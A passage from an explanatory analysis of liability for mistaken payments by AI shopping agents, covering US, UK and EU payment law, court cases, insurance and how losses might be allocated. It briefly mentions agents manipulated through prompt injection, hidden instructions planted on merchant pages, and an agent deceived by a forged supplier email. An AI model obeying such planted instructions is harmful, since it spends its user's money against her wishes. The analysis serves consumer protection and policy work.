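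When an agent misreads an instruction, these terms mostly confirm what Regulation E probably means. Citi goes further. If a thief steals a password that the customer had given to an agent, Citi considers whatever the thief does authorised by her. This conflicts with Regulation E, since she gave the password to the agent's developer and not to the thief. An agreement can lower her liability below the federal limits, but US law doesn't let her waive her rights under those limits. A bank also can't disclaim its legal duty to investigate a reported error.

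A bank's contract can't turn every theft into an authorised payment, so Blaze Media (2026) went too far in concluding from such terms that the banks can't be held accountable for funds lost through rogue agents. Citi's terms make an exception for applicable law where an agent exceeds its authority, but not in the sentence on leaked credentials. That sentence may still save the bank money by discouraging customers from filing valid claims.

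Other companies see a commercial opportunity in accepting some of the risk. Kiplinger reported that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by agents. The article doesn't specify which agents qualify, what counts as incorrect or how much a customer can claim. If the guarantee is limited to approved agents, it won't cover someone who installs an open-source agent and gives it her card number. Blaze Media quoted David Sacks as saying that American Express is also an authorised connection in Meta's agent Muse. Such a connection lets a card company recognise the agent and cut it off, so the company can promise more protection.

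### Can the customer recover the money from someone else?

The customer can't easily cancel the purchase by arguing that no human agreed to it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The act lets people undo some typing errors they make when dealing with a seller's software, but not errors made by their own software.

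She could sue the developer for a defective product or for negligence. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would sue over small sums. Legal fees could easily exceed the $4,500 overspend, and online services often require arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group. US courts are also reluctant to award damages for a defective product when the only harm is financial.

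A developer that secretly took commissions would be more exposed to liability. A human agent usually has to disclose such a conflict of interest and get the client's consent. Symposium participants thought that hiding the commissions could also break the federal laws against deceptive practices, which regulators can enforce without each customer having to prove a $9 loss.

### Britain

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must normally refund a payment to which the customer didn't consent. The customer may have to bear the first £35 of the loss after a theft, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. These rules fit one person approving one payment. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. The user has consented to a budget but not to any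 particular purchase.

Pinsent Masons expects regulators to ask first whether the user gave the agent authority to act within certain limits, and then whether each payment stayed within them. The company that deployed the agent might be responsible for payments outside the limits. In the laptop example, the customer would be responsible for £500 and the company for at least part of the other £4,500. This approach wouldn't settle who pays when the agent stays under £500 but buys the wrong laptop.

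Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) concentrates on cases where an agent stays within a broad permission but does something its user couldn't reasonably have expected. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice, or pay one that matches a purchase order although the goods are in dispute. The law firm argues that people won't trust agents if users bear all these losses, and that agents may be uneconomic for providers if providers bear them all. It also warns that the AI company, the wallet, the bank and the merchant may each have a contract that makes somebody else liable.

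The UK government hasn't chosen a rule on who pays, but in a consultation that ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026 it asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. It also proposed a legal right of access to support new kinds of variable recurring payments. The bank holds the limits for such payments, so it would be harder to dispute afterwards what the customer had allowed.

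The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends clear liability rules, a dispute procedure and "Know Your Agent" identity checks. It suggests that industry should lead the work on standards at first. That would bring in technical knowledge, but banks and developers would be writing rules about losses they would rather not bear, so consumer groups need a real say.

British banks already reimburse some payments that customers made themselves. Since October 2024, people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer have usually been able to claim back up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement, and the customer may have to bear the first £100 of the loss.

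If the fraudster tricked only her agent, she might have no claim under either system. Her bank could say that the transfer was authorised because she had consented to the agent's payments, and that the scam reimbursement rules didn't cover it because nobody had deceived her personally. Pinsent Masons thinks the scheme will probably have to cover agents manipulated through prompt injection, and asks whether a developer should pay when the weakness was in its software. Such an extension wouldn't help with misreading, because no one committed a fraud. The scheme also excludes card payments, which many shopping agents use.

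### The European Union and the courts

EU law is similar to Britain's. Banks must refund unauthorised payments quickly, and customers bear at most €50 of the loss after a theft unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The EU has no special liability rule for payments made by agents. Under a reform that EU negotiators agreed in November 2025, online platforms that learned of fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate banks for some scam refunds. This could set a precedent for making technology companies cover losses that banks have already refunded.

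The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but leaves purely financial losses to national law. For example, it might help someone whose agent deleted the only copy of her family photos, but not someone whose agent overpaid for a laptop. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

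There seems to be no published judgment on who bears the loss when an agent built on a language model makes a mistaken payment. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a chatbot's false statement, not a payment. A closer precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. After a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine, automated programs traded ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that they were binding and that the exchange had broken its contract.

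The judges asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. This approach worked because the programs followed fixed rules. If a language model accepts an absurd price, its developer may never have considered anything like that trade, so examining the developer's intentions would reveal little. A court might instead examine the information given to the model before it accepted the price, which would make the agent's records important evidence.

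### What insurance covers

Home insurance is unlikely to cover the $5,000. Standard US home policies have traditionally paid around $500 for misuse of a bank card, and they exclude use by a person the customer entrusted with the card. An insurer could therefore raise the same objection as the bank.

Courts have disagreed about whether a company's crime insurance covers losses from forged emails, even in cases that didn't involve AI agents. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a US manufacturer sent about $834,000 to a thief who had impersonated a supplier by email, and an appeals court made the insurer pay. Two years earlier, in *Apache v. Great American*, another appeals court had refused cover for a similar fraud because the email was only one part of the scheme. If a firm's agent read the forged email and changed the bank details itself, the firm would also have to argue over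 whether software can be deceived.

Cover for this kind of fraud often has a low limit. If the imaginary firm lost $216,000 and its policy paid at most $100,000, the firm would bear the other $116,000. Insurers also commonly require someone to phone the supplier before accepting new bank details. A firm that lets its agent skip the call could lose its cover.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to remove cover for generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and claims such as defamation, so the exclusion matters more for an agent that publishes a false accusation than for one that pays the wrong supplier. For professional and directors' liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion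 that applies to almost any use of AI. It could leave a firm without cover when a client sues over an agent's mistake.

Dedicated policies fill part of the gap. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's, began offering cover for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses each tool beforehand. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to an audit against its own standard, which includes tests of security and reliability. Such conditions can make agents safer if the insurer checks that customers meet them. However, a policy that pays only when an agent performs below its tested level is seriously limited, because it may not cover mistakes that the agent makes no more often than it did in testing, such as misreading one order in 1,000.

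### Who should bear the loss?

The choice affects how many losses occur as well as who pays for them. Ignoring reputation and legal duties, a party that cares only about cost will add a safeguard if

> its share of the loss × the loss prevented > the cost of the safeguard

Suppose agents' mistakes cost $3 per customer a year, and the developer could halve that with a check costing 40 cents. The check would save $1.50, far more than it costs, but a developer that bears none of the loss has no direct reason to add it. If the developer bears half the loss, it saves 75 cents and adds the check. If lawmakers split the loss equally among user, developer, bank and merchant, the developer saves only 37.5 cents and leaves the check out. Sharing a loss among everybody may therefore prevent less than charging one or two parties, even if it looks fair. Britain's equal split works better in this respect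 because it involves only two banks, and both can do something about scams.

Users choose the agent, write its instructions and decide how much money it can reach. If someone else always paid for losses, they would have little reason to use a separate account or a spending cap. But users can't inspect the model or test it against thousands of hostile web pages. People in Project Deal didn't notice when they had a weaker agent, so users probably won't punish a careless developer by switching. Making users pay for every loss would encourage low spending caps, but it would also keep cautious people from using agents at all.

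The case for making the developer pay is that only the developer can fix a flaw in the model for all its customers at once, and it can see a pattern in errors that look like bad luck to each customer. It could also spread the cost, in this example by charging each customer $3 more a year. But the developer doesn't control how vague a customer's instructions are or how much money the customer lets the agent access. A small company could go bankrupt after one faulty update, so without insurance or money set aside it might be unable to cover much of its customers' losses. Some open-source agents have no company behind them to pay.

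Banks are one candidate to cover the loss, because they have money, fraud departments and a procedure for disputes. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E with giving Americans the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. A bank facing thousands of $4,500 claims can also pursue a developer in a way no single customer can. But the bank doesn't see the customer's instruction to the agent, and it has no contract with the developer when the agent logs in with the customer's password. If banks had to refund every mistake in that situation, they would try to block all outside agents. They would have a better reason to accept liability for agents that connect officially, because they could set limits and require the developer to repay them.

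Merchants write their own product pages, so making them pay for losses caused by hidden instructions on those pages is easy to defend, since it removes the profit from planting such instructions. They can also easily question a strange order, such as 500 apples for a household that usually buys five. But an honest grocer who delivers what the agent ordered has done nothing wrong. If such grocers had to pay every time an agent misread something, small shops might refuse orders from agents, while large ones could absorb the cost.

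The most sensible rule would charge whoever could have prevented the particular loss most cheaply, which often depends on who knew about the spending limit. If the customer's $500 cap was in a signed mandate or a bank setting, the company that should have enforced it ought to pay the $4,500 excess. If she only typed the cap into a chat, the developer should pay, because no other company could have acted on it. The customer would still be responsible for the $500 she had agreed to spend, which gives her a reason to choose the limit carefully.

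Deciding case by case who pays would require more investigation than always charging the same party, and for a $40 mistake the investigation could cost more than the refund. Banks could refund small losses automatically and bill developers in bulk, limiting claims per customer to discourage false ones. If someone runs an open-source agent on her own computer with her own bank password, there may be no developer to bill, and she would probably bear the loss.
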